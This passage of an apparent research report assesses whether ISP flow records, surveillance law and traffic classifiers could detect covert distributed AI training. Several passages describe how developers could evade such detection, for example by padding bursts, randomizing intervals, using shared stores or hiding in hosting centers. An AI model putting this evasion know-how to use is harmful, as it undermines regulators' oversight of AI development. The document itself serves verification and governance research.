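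The buyers include intelligence and military agencies. 404 Media learned from internal documents that an American counterintelligence agency bought access partly because requests to bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could take days. Vice found that this agency, the Navy, the Army and Cyber Command had together paid at least $3.5 million. The NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, confirmed in a December 2023 letter that the NSA also bought flow data, on devices outside and sometimes inside the United States, ABC17 News reported. The purchases include data on purely domestic communications, according to the letter as quoted by Techdirt.

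404 Media's *U.S. Nuke Agency Buys Internet Backbone Data* reports a claim that Team Cymru's tool covers more than 90% of the world's internet traffic. This is compatible with a sampling rate of one in 10,000 if "covers" refers to the networks that supply data rather than the share of packets recorded. Whether the tool could reveal a training run depends on whether the company samples packets or whole flows. Its statement refers to one in every 10,000 "netflow", which could mean either. If it samples packets, the data would include about 4,700 packets from a single 66 GB transfer in the 4-bit ring. If it samples flows, a site that sends one such transfer per round would appear only about once every 139 days.

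Flow data are most useful when the buyer already has an address to investigate. Investigators could begin with one suspected site, list the addresses it regularly exchanges traffic with, and check whether those addresses also communicate with each other. Team Cymru says that persistent, periodic traffic helps to map the servers that control hacked machines. Traffic from a training run may also be persistent and periodic, but so is traffic from scheduled backups.

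### Who may lawfully look

U.S. federal wiretap law lets internet providers intercept communications when necessary to deliver the service or protect their rights and property, but bars random monitoring except for quality checks. A separate law on recording addressing information has similar exceptions for operating and protecting the network. Routine flow records fit within these exceptions. Searching all customers' traffic for unregistered AI training would be harder to justify unless a new law required or allowed it.

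The Stored Communications Act generally stops providers from volunteering customer records to the government, but it lets them give private parties records that don't include the content of communications. This gap makes the trade in flow data possible. Wyden (2024), a senator who has long opposed warrantless surveillance, objected that agencies buy data they would otherwise need a court order to get. He argued that the sales are probably unlawful without users' informed consent. Civil society groups asked Congress in November 2026 to close the gap, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

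Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. Grayer (2026) explains in *FISA* that the government could compel phone companies and internet providers to give it access to the internet backbone. In 2024, Congress required more kinds of companies to assist, as Goitein (2026) told a congressional hearing.

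The law expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under existing orders. These orders run out on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Congress had not renewed the law by early December.

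Under Section 702, agencies select each target by an identifier such as an email address or phone number. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies could use this power to follow up on a suspected foreign developer, but would need other information to identify the developer first.

If Congress doesn't act, following up will become harder too. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A foreign government's training project might meet this test, but a private company abroad might not. Executive Order 12333 covers most collection outside the United States that targets foreigners, and that collection would continue regardless.

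British law allows broader searches. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can authorize bulk interception if its main purpose is to obtain communications sent or received by people outside the British Islands. National security must be one of the reasons, and an independent judicial commissioner has to approve the warrant. Agencies can obtain communications data in bulk from operators under a separate type of warrant, and the government can order operators to retain such data for up to 12 months. Parliament amended the law in 2024 to help intelligence agencies identify unknown people by the internet services those people use. These powers could cover a search for covert training abroad if ministers treated it as a national security matter, but they probably could not cover routine enforcement of an AI registration rule.

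The European Union's rules are stricter for providers. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires them to erase or anonymize traffic data once they no longer need it to deliver communications, except for purposes such as billing. The Open Internet Regulation of 2015 allows reasonable traffic management but forbids providers from monitoring specific content for that purpose. National governments can make exceptions for security and crime, within limits set by the EU's Court of Justice. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) partly concerned a French law on scanning traffic data for signs of terrorism. The court ruled that a member state may have all users' traffic data analyzed automatically only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and that a court or independent body must be able to review the decision. A European government that wanted to scan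 every provider's records for AI training would have to show that covert training posed such a threat.

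## How training traffic compares with video, backups and inference

Flow records can identify a training site only if its traffic differs from other customers' traffic. On a home line, the volume alone would usually reveal it, but many business lines already carry as much.

### What households send and receive

In the running example, a site in the 4-bit ring uploads 66 GB every 20 minutes. The average American cable household uploaded 58.2 GB a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Upstream Ascending* (2026) by OpenVault, which analyzes usage for broadband operators. Uploads and downloads together averaged 711 GB a month per household. The median was lower, at 482 GB, because a minority of heavy users raises the average.

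| Monthly usage | Share of US cable subscribers | Growth of that share in a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Over 250 GB | 65.1% | 3.9% |
| Over 1 TB | 23.5% | 8.7% |
| Over 2 TB | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| Over 5 TB | 0.23% | 34.2% |

Usage differs between countries, so a threshold that works in one would not suit another. British homes averaged 583 GB a month in July 2025, including uploads, according to Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026). *Estimates for Internet Traffic in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives an average of about 294 GB a month per fixed contract, counting only downloads.

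Uploads vary much more between customers than downloads do. The Japanese internet provider IIJ reports in its *Internet Infrastructure Review* (2025) that the average home customer uploaded 886 MB a day in June 2025, but the most common value was only 282 MB. The top 1% of customers accounted for 44% of all uploads, which works out to about 39 GB a day each. A site in the 4-bit ring sends 120 times as much as one of these top customers. IIJ compiled the figures by matching addresses in sampled flow records to subscriptions, so an access provider can already rank its customers by upload volume without new equipment.

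Such a ranking would also turn up many innocent customers. About 2,300 in every million American cable subscribers use more than 5 TB a month. The heaviest user in *How Aussies internet in 2025*, a summary from Australia's national broadband network, nbn, downloaded 116 TB in one month. That averages about 360 Mb/s, close to the estimated 375 Mb/s for a machine in INTELLECT-2. The summary doesn't explain what the customer was doing.

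Slow uploads rule out some kinds of training at home. Cable customers pay for an average upload speed of 47.3 Mb/s, according to OpenVault, which is enough for about 15 TB a month at full use. The 4-bit ring needs 440 Mb/s. OpenVault's *1Q26 data shows 87.4% delta as fiber upstream average tops 100 GB* (2026) gives the average upload speed of an American fiber line as 556 Mb/s, so the ring would fit but would use nearly four-fifths of the line around the clock. With 146-fold compression and a shared store, even the cable line would be fast enough. Each round would take about five minutes to upload and about six to download, and the combined traffic would exceed 5 TB in less than two and a half days.

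A house could hardly power the 117 accelerators at such a site anyway, so home lines matter mainly for volunteers with one or two machines. In Node-0, if the 303 participants were spread evenly over 32 layers, each would have uploaded and downloaded about 5.5 Mb/s, or 59 GB a day in each direction, not counting gradient averaging. Both directions together come to about 3.6 TB a month. Even with a normal household's usage added, the total would be below the 5 TB tier, but the uploads would be about 30 times the cable average.

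### Video and software downloads

In the first quarter of the year, video made up 48% of home downloads in OpenVault's *OVBI* (2026), or roughly 10 GB a day for the average American cable household. Its share on the Australian network is 43%. IIJ found that traffic from companies with a lot of video, such as Google and ByteDance, peaks from evening into the night.

A video player downloads several seconds of film at a time, waits while the viewer watches, and then refills its buffer. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, recorded this pattern in 12 YouTube videos to compare it with AI services. In most one-second windows, either data arrived quickly or hardly any moved. In the quiet windows, most of the traffic was upload, because the player kept sending small signals to the server. An observer using the direction of traffic as a clue therefore has to add up bytes over minutes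 or hours.

Video differs from a training burst in size as well as direction. Four seconds of film at 15 Mb/s is 7.5 MB, while each site in the 4-bit ring receives 66 GB per round. Updates for very small models are closer in size to video. Those in Sarfi and colleagues' tests are 17 MB, equal to about nine seconds of the same film, though each replica also has to upload one.

Software updates can cause large downloads at many addresses at once. On the Australian network, the two highest peaks of 2025 coincided with updates to the game Fortnite. Someone comparing addresses would see thousands of them download a similar amount from the same delivery network within hours, much as participants in Covenant-72B did every 21 minutes. But game updates come out weeks apart, and players don't upload anything of similar size beforehand.

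Companies also distribute AI models this way. Sending a new version of a 70-billion-parameter model to an inference site takes 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, the same size as an uncompressed 16-bit training update. A single transfer of that size is therefore weak evidence of training, but 72 a day would be much harder to explain without training.

### Backups, cameras and file sharing

No single use dominates uploads. Video calls and other real-time communication make up 24% of uploads on the Australian network. In the United States, OpenVault reports that cloud synchronization is the largest category, at 15–16% of the uploads it could classify and up to 25.5% on lines of 1 Gb/s or faster. That category includes ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, so these figures don't separate backups from AI services.

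The volumes in the rest of this subsection are hypothetical. Suppose a company stores 50 TB and changes 2% of it each day. Its nightly backup sends 1 TB to one provider, taking eight hours at about 280 Mb/s. The first full copy would take more than four and a half days at 1 Gb/s. A first home backup of 500 GB would use all the upload capacity of an average cable line for almost a day, and later backups would be far smaller.

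During those eight hours, the company's backup uploads at about two-thirds of the mean rate of the 4-bit ring. However, the company receives almost nothing back, and the backup's size changes from night to night with the amount of new data, whereas a replica's update is the same size in every round. Hourly backups would look more like training rounds, but their sizes would still vary with the working day.

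Security cameras can upload all day at a steady rate. Four home cameras streaming continuously at 2 Mb/s each send a total of 86 GB a day, more than the estimate for a Node-0 volunteer. A business with 100 cameras at 4 Mb/s each sends 4.3 TB a day, nearly as much as a site in the 4-bit ring. Cameras receive very little, so the direction of the traffic distinguishes them from sites in a ring. Cameras that record only when something moves send much less, and their traffic rises and falls with the activity in front of them.

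File-sharing programs such as BitTorrent send large amounts of data in both directions, directly between users. Someone who shares popular files on an average cable line could upload up to 511 GB a day, slightly less than a machine in INTELLECT-1. A file sharer typically contacts many strangers, who change as people finish their downloads, while a machine in a ring has the same two neighbors throughout. NoLoCo's random pairing looks more like file sharing at first, but the partners come from a small group and soon repeat.

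Port numbers may help too. IIJ treats a connection with high, changeable port numbers at both ends as probable peer-to-peer traffic, and only about 6% of its broadband traffic used TCP connections of this kind. About 76% used port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, but a training site could use that port too.

### Copies between business data centers

Businesses copy databases and files between data centers so that one can take over if another fails. This replication traffic probably resembles training traffic more closely than any home internet traffic does. It runs for months between a few fixed addresses, often through an encrypted tunnel, and can move terabytes a day.

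Some systems send each change immediately, which produces a continuous stream. Others collect changes and send them at set intervals, sometimes every few minutes. A company that copied its changes every 20 minutes would have to alter about 4.7 TB of data a day to match the 4-bit ring's volume, which would be a lot for an office but not for a large online service.

The amount of data in each copy still depends on what the company's users do, so it normally rises during the day and falls at night. Most of it also flows one way if one data center is active and the other is a standby. If both serve users, data flows in both directions, and an observer may be able to distinguish the copies from training traffic only by how their size varies. Ordinary replication would rarely involve 16 sites all exchanging equal amounts of data at the same moment, but a provider that serves only one of the sites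 couldn't see this.

### How much traffic inference produces

AI inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The same accelerators can do both training and inference, so the owner of a training site could claim to be running a chatbot service. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), an expired draft submitted to the IETF, points out that inference for the public has to reach users over the internet, while training can stay inside a data center or on private lines.

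At four bytes per token, a site that generates 10,000 tokens per second sends only about 0.3 Mb/s of text. But chatbots usually display a reply as the model generates it, and a service may send each token in a separate message with its own labels and headers. If each message takes 200 bytes, the same site sends 16 Mb/s.

The 200-byte assumption is plausible but uncertain. Network headers and encryption add roughly 60 bytes to a small packet, which leaves about 140 for the token and its labels. If a service groups several tokens into one packet, the overhead per token falls. Nguyen and colleagues note that providers don't disclose how they group tokens, and that encryption hides the grouping from anyone recording the traffic.

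A 2025 measurement falls between the two estimates. Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source*, sent 1,000 school mathematics questions to each of several models and recorded an average of 7,593 bytes per question and reply. If a reply had about 200 tokens, this is 38 bytes per token, or 3 Mb/s for the site. Some of those bytes were used to set up encrypted connections, so longer replies would use fewer bytes per token. The models are also old, and newer ones often write far longer answers.

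Inference traffic depends as much on the assumed speed as on the message size. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the example site, which trains on about 83,000 tokens per second, could in principle process 250,000 per second in inference. Generating text is usually slower because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the last column below is an upper limit.

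| Assumption | Bytes per token | At 10,000 tokens per second | At 250,000 tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text alone | 4 | 0.3 Mb/s | 8 Mb/s |
| Average from Koneva and colleagues, with 200-token replies | 38 | 3 Mb/s | 76 Mb/s |
| One 200-byte message per token | 200 | 16 Mb/s | 400 Mb/s |

Text inference produces nearly as much outgoing traffic as the 4-bit ring under extreme assumptions. Under more realistic ones, it produces much less than the ring but possibly more than the 13 Mb/s that a site with 146-fold compression uploads. A rule that limited traffic to what text inference needs could therefore stop training that uses the 4-bit ring but miss the uploads from training with 146-fold compression.

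Requests can also contain more data than replies, because an AI agent working on a long task may send its whole history with each new request. If requests contain 20 tokens for every token generated, a site that generates 10,000 tokens per second receives about 6.4 Mb/s of text. In the one coding session Nguyen and colleagues recorded, a single human instruction led to 24 requests over 15 minutes. Apart from one large file download, data came back at about one-hundredth of the rate in the other text sessions.

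The direction of traffic is a poor guide to identifying inference in general. On mobile networks, 71% of ChatGPT traffic flows toward the user, according to Ericsson figures reported by RCR Wireless. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share flowing toward the user ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the task and the stage of the exchange. Users who request an image send a few words and receive a large file, while those who ask about a picture send a large file and receive a few words.

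Images and video need far more capacity than text. If each of the 117 accelerators produced one 1.5 MB image per second, the site would send about 1.4 Gb/s, close to the 1.75 Gb/s of the 16-bit ring. Streaming generated video to 100 viewers at 5 Mb/s each would take 500 Mb/s. These rates are assumptions, but a site serving images or video could send as much data as a training site. It would receive little, though, and its traffic would rise and fall with user demand.

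AI services have barely changed the overall mix of internet traffic so far. AppLogic Networks' *2026 Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2026) reports that AI traffic on fixed networks grew 90% but is still a small share of the total.

### Training beside the other classes

The table compares three training patterns with ordinary traffic. The training rows use the running example. Continuous fragments follow the Decoupled DiLoCo schedule and are exchanged in a ring at 4 bits per value. Burst durations assume a 10 Gb/s line.

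| Traffic | Direction | Volume per day | Timing | Duration | Remote addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, rare large bursts | Equal both ways | 4.7 TB each way | Every 20 minutes | 53 s per burst | Two fixed neighbors |
| Training, compressed bursts through a store | 15 times more in than out | 0.14 TB out, 2.1 TB in | Every 20 minutes | 1.5 s out, 23 s in | A storage host |
| Training, continuous fragments | Equal both ways | About 20 TB each way | Constant | Weeks or months | Two fixed neighbors |
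| Video in an average home | Almost all in | About 10 GB | Mostly evenings | Seconds per chunk, hours per session | Large video networks |
| Software updates | Almost all in | None on most days, then many GB | When a new version appears | Minutes or hours | A delivery network |
| Backup of a 50 TB business | Almost all out | About 1 TB | Nightly | 8 hours | One provider |
| 100 business cameras | Almost all out | 4.3 TB | Constant | Continuous | One provider |
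| File sharing on a cable line | Both ways | Up to 511 GB out | Any time | Hours or days | Many, changing |
| Replication between data centers | One or both ways | Up to many TB | Constant or at set intervals | Seconds to continuous | A few fixed sites |
| Text inference, 10,000 tokens per second | Usually more out | 3–173 GB out | Follows demand | Seconds or minutes per reply | Many users, or a gateway |
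| Image generation on 117 accelerators | Almost all out | Up to 15 TB | Follows demand | Seconds per image | Many users, or a gateway |

Large bursts in a ring are the easiest pattern to distinguish because they combine several features, while other traffic usually has only one or two of them. The volumes match in both directions, the bursts stay the same size from round to round, and they continue through nights and weekends. Sending the bursts at irregular intervals would not change their size or balance, but padding them with extra data could disguise their size.

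Compressed bursts through a store are harder to recognize by direction, because homes also download far more than they upload. The training site downloads 15 times as much as it uploads, which falls between OpenVault's ratios of 23 for residential customers in the first quarter and 11.2 for cable households in the second. Those two ratios probably describe different groups of customers, because the gap is too large to have arisen in one quarter. The site also contacts an address that many ordinary customers use. Its total traffic makes it recognizable on a home line, since it moves as much data in a day as an average cable household does in three months. With sufficiently detailed records, the provider could also look for a fixed-size upload followed by a much larger download every 20 minutes.

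Sending fragments continuously produces a nearly constant stream that is balanced in both directions, but replication and busy private networks can produce one too. The lack of a daily cycle is a clue, but camera traffic lacks one too, and IIJ found that even Apple's traffic to homes stays steady all day, probably because of automatic updates. At 20 TB a day in each direction, the fragments would still stand out on any line that doesn't normally carry large server workloads. A Node-0 volunteer's much smaller stream would be easier to mistake for cameras or file sharing.

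### Home lines and business lines

A provider can compare a home customer with many similar customers, but it has no such baseline for businesses. IIJ leaves businesses out of its usage distribution because their habits vary so much that they would distort it. OpenVault found that non-residential customers download only 7.3 times as much as they upload, and that cloud connections account for 20% of uploads. Business usage can also jump for ordinary reasons. OpenVault reported in 2025 that business uploads and downloads on the busiest day had both more than doubled as workplaces reopened.

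A developer with 117 accelerators at each site would almost certainly need commercial premises, so a business line is the more relevant case for covert training. On a 10 Gb/s line, the 4-bit ring uses about 4% of the capacity on average, and the continuous fragments use about 18%. The compressed run averages 190 Mb/s of downloads, about as much as 38 office workers watching video at 5 Mb/s each. It could pass for office video during working hours, but it would continue through the night.

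In a hosting center, training traffic would not stand out even at night, because other customers may include video services that send data around the clock and backup companies that receive it every evening. A backup company with 100 clients like the one in the example would receive 100 TB a night, five times what the heaviest of the three training patterns receives in a day. If the developer also rents out servers or runs an image service at the same site, all the traffic may leave through the same few addresses, and the training bursts would add little to a large and changing total.

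Thresholds on home lines will also need regular revision. Average uploads on American cable lines grew by 19.2% in a year, and at that pace they would double in about four years. The share of cable households above 5 TB a month would double in less than two and a half years at its current growth rate. Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) found a similar trend in mobile uploads, which grew faster than downloads at 43 of 55 operators.

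## Laboratory tests of encrypted traffic classification

Searches of research preprints found no published test of whether an observer can pick out DiLoCo-style traffic from other encrypted traffic. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI inference, states that low-communication training can give each machine a computing and bandwidth profile "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". That claim is too strong for the running example, in which a site in the 4-bit ring uploads more in an hour than an average American cable household does in three months. It may be true of heavily compressed updates, or of a site on a busy business line, but none of the experiments below tests it directly.

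The closest experiments concern federated learning. The searches found three, all involving Md Nahid Hasan Shuvo and Moinul Hossain of George Mason University. In each, the observer tries to work out what kind of model a device is training. This is easier than finding training among other traffic, because the observer mostly knows in advance that the device is taking part.

### Recognizing the type of model

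A round of federated learning resembles DiLoCo with a central server. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) explains that the traffic reveals something about the model because the size of an update depends on the number of parameters, and the length of the quiet period between exchanges depends on how long the device takes to compute.

*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) describes the earliest of the three experiments, which ran on a single PC. Shuvo and Hossain trained three classifiers to distinguish convolutional networks, which mostly process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. They used 16 traffic recordings for training and another 23 for testing. One classifier got all 23 right, and the other two each got 22 right (95.7%).

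Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge that such a small collection probably led to overfitting, in which a classifier learns the peculiarities of its examples instead of a general pattern. The classifiers may also have recognized the task rather than the type of network, because the convolutional networks all trained on images and the recurrent ones on a record of sunspots. The test was also far too small to measure false positives. The best classifier mistook none of the 11 recurrent recordings for convolutional ones, but with so few recordings, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 24% (at 95% confidence).

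In the second experiment, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used three real devices on a Wi-Fi network. The observer captured encrypted packets at the access point, which carried all traffic between the devices and the server, and divided the captured traffic into segments of about five minutes. The researchers compared two kinds of features. Summary features describe a whole segment and include the average number of packets per second and the spread of packet sizes in each direction. Packet features include a histogram of packet lengths and details of the first and last packets.

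The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of targets the classifier finds). A perfect score is 1. The open test also included types of models the classifier hadn't been trained on.

| Features | Convolutional, closed test | Recurrent, closed test | Convolutional, open test | Recurrent, open test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summary only | 0.971 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.917 |
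| Packet only | 0.876 | 0.688 | 0.510 | 0.554 |
| Both | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.879 |

The combined classifier did best on familiar models, but the summaries alone did slightly better on unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging for observers who have only coarse records, but these summaries were based on every packet, and routers usually record only a sample. Scores in the open test varied a lot between repetitions. In that test, about 84% of the segments that the combined classifier labeled convolutional were labeled correctly. The rest came from other kinds of models, since the test contained no films or backups.

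Scores rose as the segments grew from one minute to four. They began to fall beyond seven minutes because longer segments blurred several rounds and idle periods together. With 20-minute rounds, a detector would need segments of several hours to capture a repeating pattern, and features designed for five-minute segments might not work.

FLINT, the third experiment, used much coarser data. A 5G base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that tell each device when to send or receive data, and how much. Anyone nearby with a suitable radio receiver can pick up these messages without access to the network. Shuvo and colleagues used them to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, the type behind most language models, with an average F1 score of 0.930. Traffic volume alone wasn't enough to separate models with similar numbers of parameters, so the classifier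 also used the timing of the training rounds.

Two parts of the method are relevant to wider searches. Base stations keep changing the identifiers they assign to devices, so the researchers had to link old identifiers to new ones by timing. An identifier that appears just after another disappears probably belongs to the same device, while two that are active at once can't. An investigator could try the same with training sites whose addresses change. The radio receiver also misses some messages, so FLINT inserts typical rounds wherever the time between two downloads is more than 1.8 times the usual spacing. That makes sense for a device that is known to be training, but on a line whose use is unknown it would add a regular pattern that the real traffic may not have.

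### Films and chatbot conversations

The idea that encrypted traffic keeps a recognizable shape is older than these experiments. *Beauty and the Burst* (Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer, 2017) used it to identify videos. A video arrives in bursts, and a busy scene takes more bytes than a still one, so the sequence of burst sizes forms a fingerprint of the video. A neural network could recognize this fingerprint even from coarse measurements.

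To use this method, the observer has to record the video beforehand. An investigator would have no recording of a covert training run, and wouldn't learn much from its sequence of burst sizes anyway, because every update is about the same size. The investigator would need to recognize training in general, from fewer distinctive details.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) applies a similar attack to chatbots. The attack infers the topic of a user's question from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the reply, and it works across providers, including some that send several tokens together. An investigator might use these packet patterns to check an owner's claim that a suspicious site runs a chatbot service. But the attack needs the sequence of packets in a conversation, which sampled flow records don't preserve, so the investigator would have to arrange a full recording of traffic at the site.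 Even then, many users' replies might share one encrypted tunnel.

### Recognizing training jobs inside a data center

Flow data can separate training jobs from one another inside a data center. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for a large commercial training platform and used there since October 2024. The platform's customers rent machines without revealing how they organize their jobs, so its engineers needed another way to find out why training was slow. Network switches copy traffic information to a separate server, which compiles flow records for the processors.

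The system starts with each processor in its own group. Whenever two processors exchange data, it merges their groups. Processors inside the same machine can communicate without using a switch, so some parts of a job may still look separate. The system therefore uses the platform's hardware map to merge groups that occupy exactly the same machines. It found 19 training jobs from one minute of data on 2,880 processors, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed these jobs with the customers.

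It then works out how each job divides its work. The gaps between flows are much longer from one training step to the next than within a step, so a statistical test for sudden changes can find where each step begins. Within a step, the intermediate results that one processor sends another are all the same size, while gradient averaging produces flows of several sizes. In five jobs with 1,024 processors each, this rule classified 96% of the communicating pairs correctly from one minute of data and 99.6% from ten. Both figures rose to 100% with a second rule, that if processor A averages gradients with B and B with C, then A must also average with C.

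Flow sizes can be mixed even when training updates are equally large in every round, because the software can divide the updates among connections in different ways. An observer looking for training on the internet should therefore add up all the bytes that two sites exchange in a round before comparing rounds.

The method depends on conditions that don't exist on the public internet. Every workload on the platform is a training job, so any group of processors that communicate with each other must be running one. Merging internet addresses in the same way would soon put nearly every customer into a single group, because they use the same few large services. Cloudflare alone would connect the participants in Covenant-72B to a vast number of unrelated households. An investigator could first discard all traffic except large, balanced exchanges, which would help find a ring of sites but would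 remove participants that use a shared store.

If a replica occupies one site, its step-by-step gradient averaging stays inside that site. An outside observer sees only the exchange between replicas, possibly from a single address shared by all 117 processors. The observer also has no map of the hardware, and a virtual private network would merge the separate flows. The remaining clues are stable communication partners, repeated volumes and regular timing. Jiang and colleagues had no other traffic to test against, so it is unknown how often these clues would produce false alarms.

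### Following a rhythm that drifts

The simplest way to find regular traffic is to look for a fixed interval between bursts, but in real training the interval varies, as the interruptions to INTELLECT-1 showed.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how much such drift matters when trying to detect training from a power meter outside a data center. Processors use more power while computing than while exchanging gradients, so consumption rises and falls about once a second. They simulated five-minute power readings from data centers that were mainly training or mainly running inference, then compared tests for one fixed frequency with a tracker that follows a slowly changing one.

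The tracker divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency band that the path occupies in frame $j$, and $L_{k_j,j}$ measures how far that band stands out from the others. The penalty $\lambda$ lowers the score of paths with large jumps. A real rhythm scores high even if it drifts, whereas random noise rarely stays strong along one smooth path.

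Both methods raised false alarms on 1% of the inference readings. With a perfectly stable rhythm, the better fixed test detected 98% of training runs and the tracker detected all of them. With a moderate drift of 0.4 cycles per second, the fixed test detected only 23%, while the tracker caught every run. Even at the largest drift, the tracker detected 96%. Kimpson and colleagues also found that an operator could hide some runs by disguising the rhythm, but that this would take considerable computation.

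Internet traffic provides far fewer repetitions. A five-minute power reading contains about 300 cycles. At one round every 20 minutes, an observer would need more than four days of flow records to see as many. The tracker also relies on gradual drift, so it would have no smooth path to follow if a developer chose each gap at random between 26 and 102 minutes, as the scheduler of Twelftree and colleagues could in the running example.

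Coarse records can erase a repeating pattern. In the power study, detection fell to 33% when the meter took one reading per second instead of two or more, because the readings were too infrequent to capture a cycle of about a second. One-minute flow records hide the fragments of Decoupled DiLoCo for the same reason.

The tracker detects periodic schedules, but training isn't the only activity that produces them. Kimpson and colleagues mention that large batches of inference and hardware power management could produce similar rhythms. On the internet, scheduled backups and copies between data centers could also produce them. The results also come entirely from simulated readings, and the researchers built the inference part of the simulation themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. The false-alarm rate at a real facility could therefore be quite different.

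### Why high scores often don't carry over

Traffic classifiers have a long record of impressive test results that they don't reproduce on real networks. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed classifiers that read the raw bytes of packets. Many researchers had tested them on collections recorded before 2018, which contain traffic with outdated encryption or none at all. Most of the supposed classifiers of encrypted traffic had mistakenly used unencrypted data.

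The reviewers also ran 348 experiments in which they hid parts of the input to see what leading classifiers relied on. They found overfitting to details unrelated to the application, such as values that computers choose at random when they open a connection. If packets from one connection end up in both the training data and the test data, a classifier can label the test packets correctly by matching those values. A classifier can also rely on addresses if all examples of one category come from the same server, but it would then fail if the same application ran on a different server.

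The review leaves out classifiers that use only sizes and timing, so it doesn't directly undermine the federated learning experiments. According to Wickramasinghe and colleagues, length is the only thing a classifier can learn from data encrypted with TLS 1.3, which makes sizes and timing more promising for detecting training. But these classifiers can have similar leaks. Segments cut from one recording share the same device, network and model, so a classifier trained on some of them has an unfair advantage when tested on the rest.

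*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) recommends designing experiments to prevent data leakage and splitting the data realistically. For AI training, researchers would have to keep entire sites, networks and training runs out of the data the classifier learns from. For example, a classifier that learned from INTELLECT-1's ring would be tested on Covenant-72B's uploads to a shared store.

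Classifiers can also be weak at rejecting unfamiliar applications, which a closed test does not measure because every sample belongs to a category the classifier knows. Real networks carry applications missing from the recorded data, and the classifier has to reject them all. In the Wi-Fi experiment, adding unfamiliar types of AI models, whose traffic varies far less than ordinary business traffic, lowered the combined F1 score for recurrent networks from 0.980 to 0.879.

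### How rare targets produce false alarms

Even a classifier that keeps its accuracy on real networks could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose providers check 100 million lines, of which 1,000 take part in a training run. If the classifier finds 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it raises 990 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so one alarm in 102 is real. If each false alarm took an hour to rule out, checking them all would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

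In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the base rate (here 1 in 100,000), $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate. Raising $d$ from 99% to 100% would add only ten correct alarms. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than in the example.

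The precision figures from laboratory tests don't apply here, because those tests contain similar numbers of examples from each category. Precision would be even lower for a smaller run. If only the 16 sites of the running example were among the 100 million lines, one alarm in about 6,300 would be real.

Such low false-positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a detector checks $n$ unrelated innocent lines without a false alarm, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 innocent lines, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. None of the experiments described here tested close to 3,000.

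An investigator could first narrow the search to heavy users. At the rate for American cable subscribers, about 230,000 of the 100 million lines would use more than 5 TB a month. If the false-positive rate stayed at 0.1%, these lines would produce about 230 false alarms. But heavy users' traffic looks the most like training. If all 100,000 original false alarms came from heavy users, narrowing the search would remove none of them. It would also miss volunteers with little traffic.

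### What repeated rounds add

Training continues for weeks, so an observer can check each line many times. Suppose the detector examines one day of traffic at a time, and an investigator follows up only on lines that it flags every day. If errors on different days are independent, the daily false-positive rates multiply, so a rate of 0.1% falls to one in a million after two days.

The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the first day's false alarms come from lines that always look like training, such as the line of a company that copies its databases every 20 minutes.

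| Days with an alarm | Real participants flagged | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, one-tenth persistent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 990 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 980 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 3 | 970 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

Three days of records practically solve the problem if errors are independent from day to day. But if the look-alikes are persistent, 10,000 false alarms remain no matter how long the observer watches, and more than nine in ten alarms are still false after three days. The observer can also keep missing the same site, because if another customer's traffic hides its bursts one day, it will probably hide them the next.

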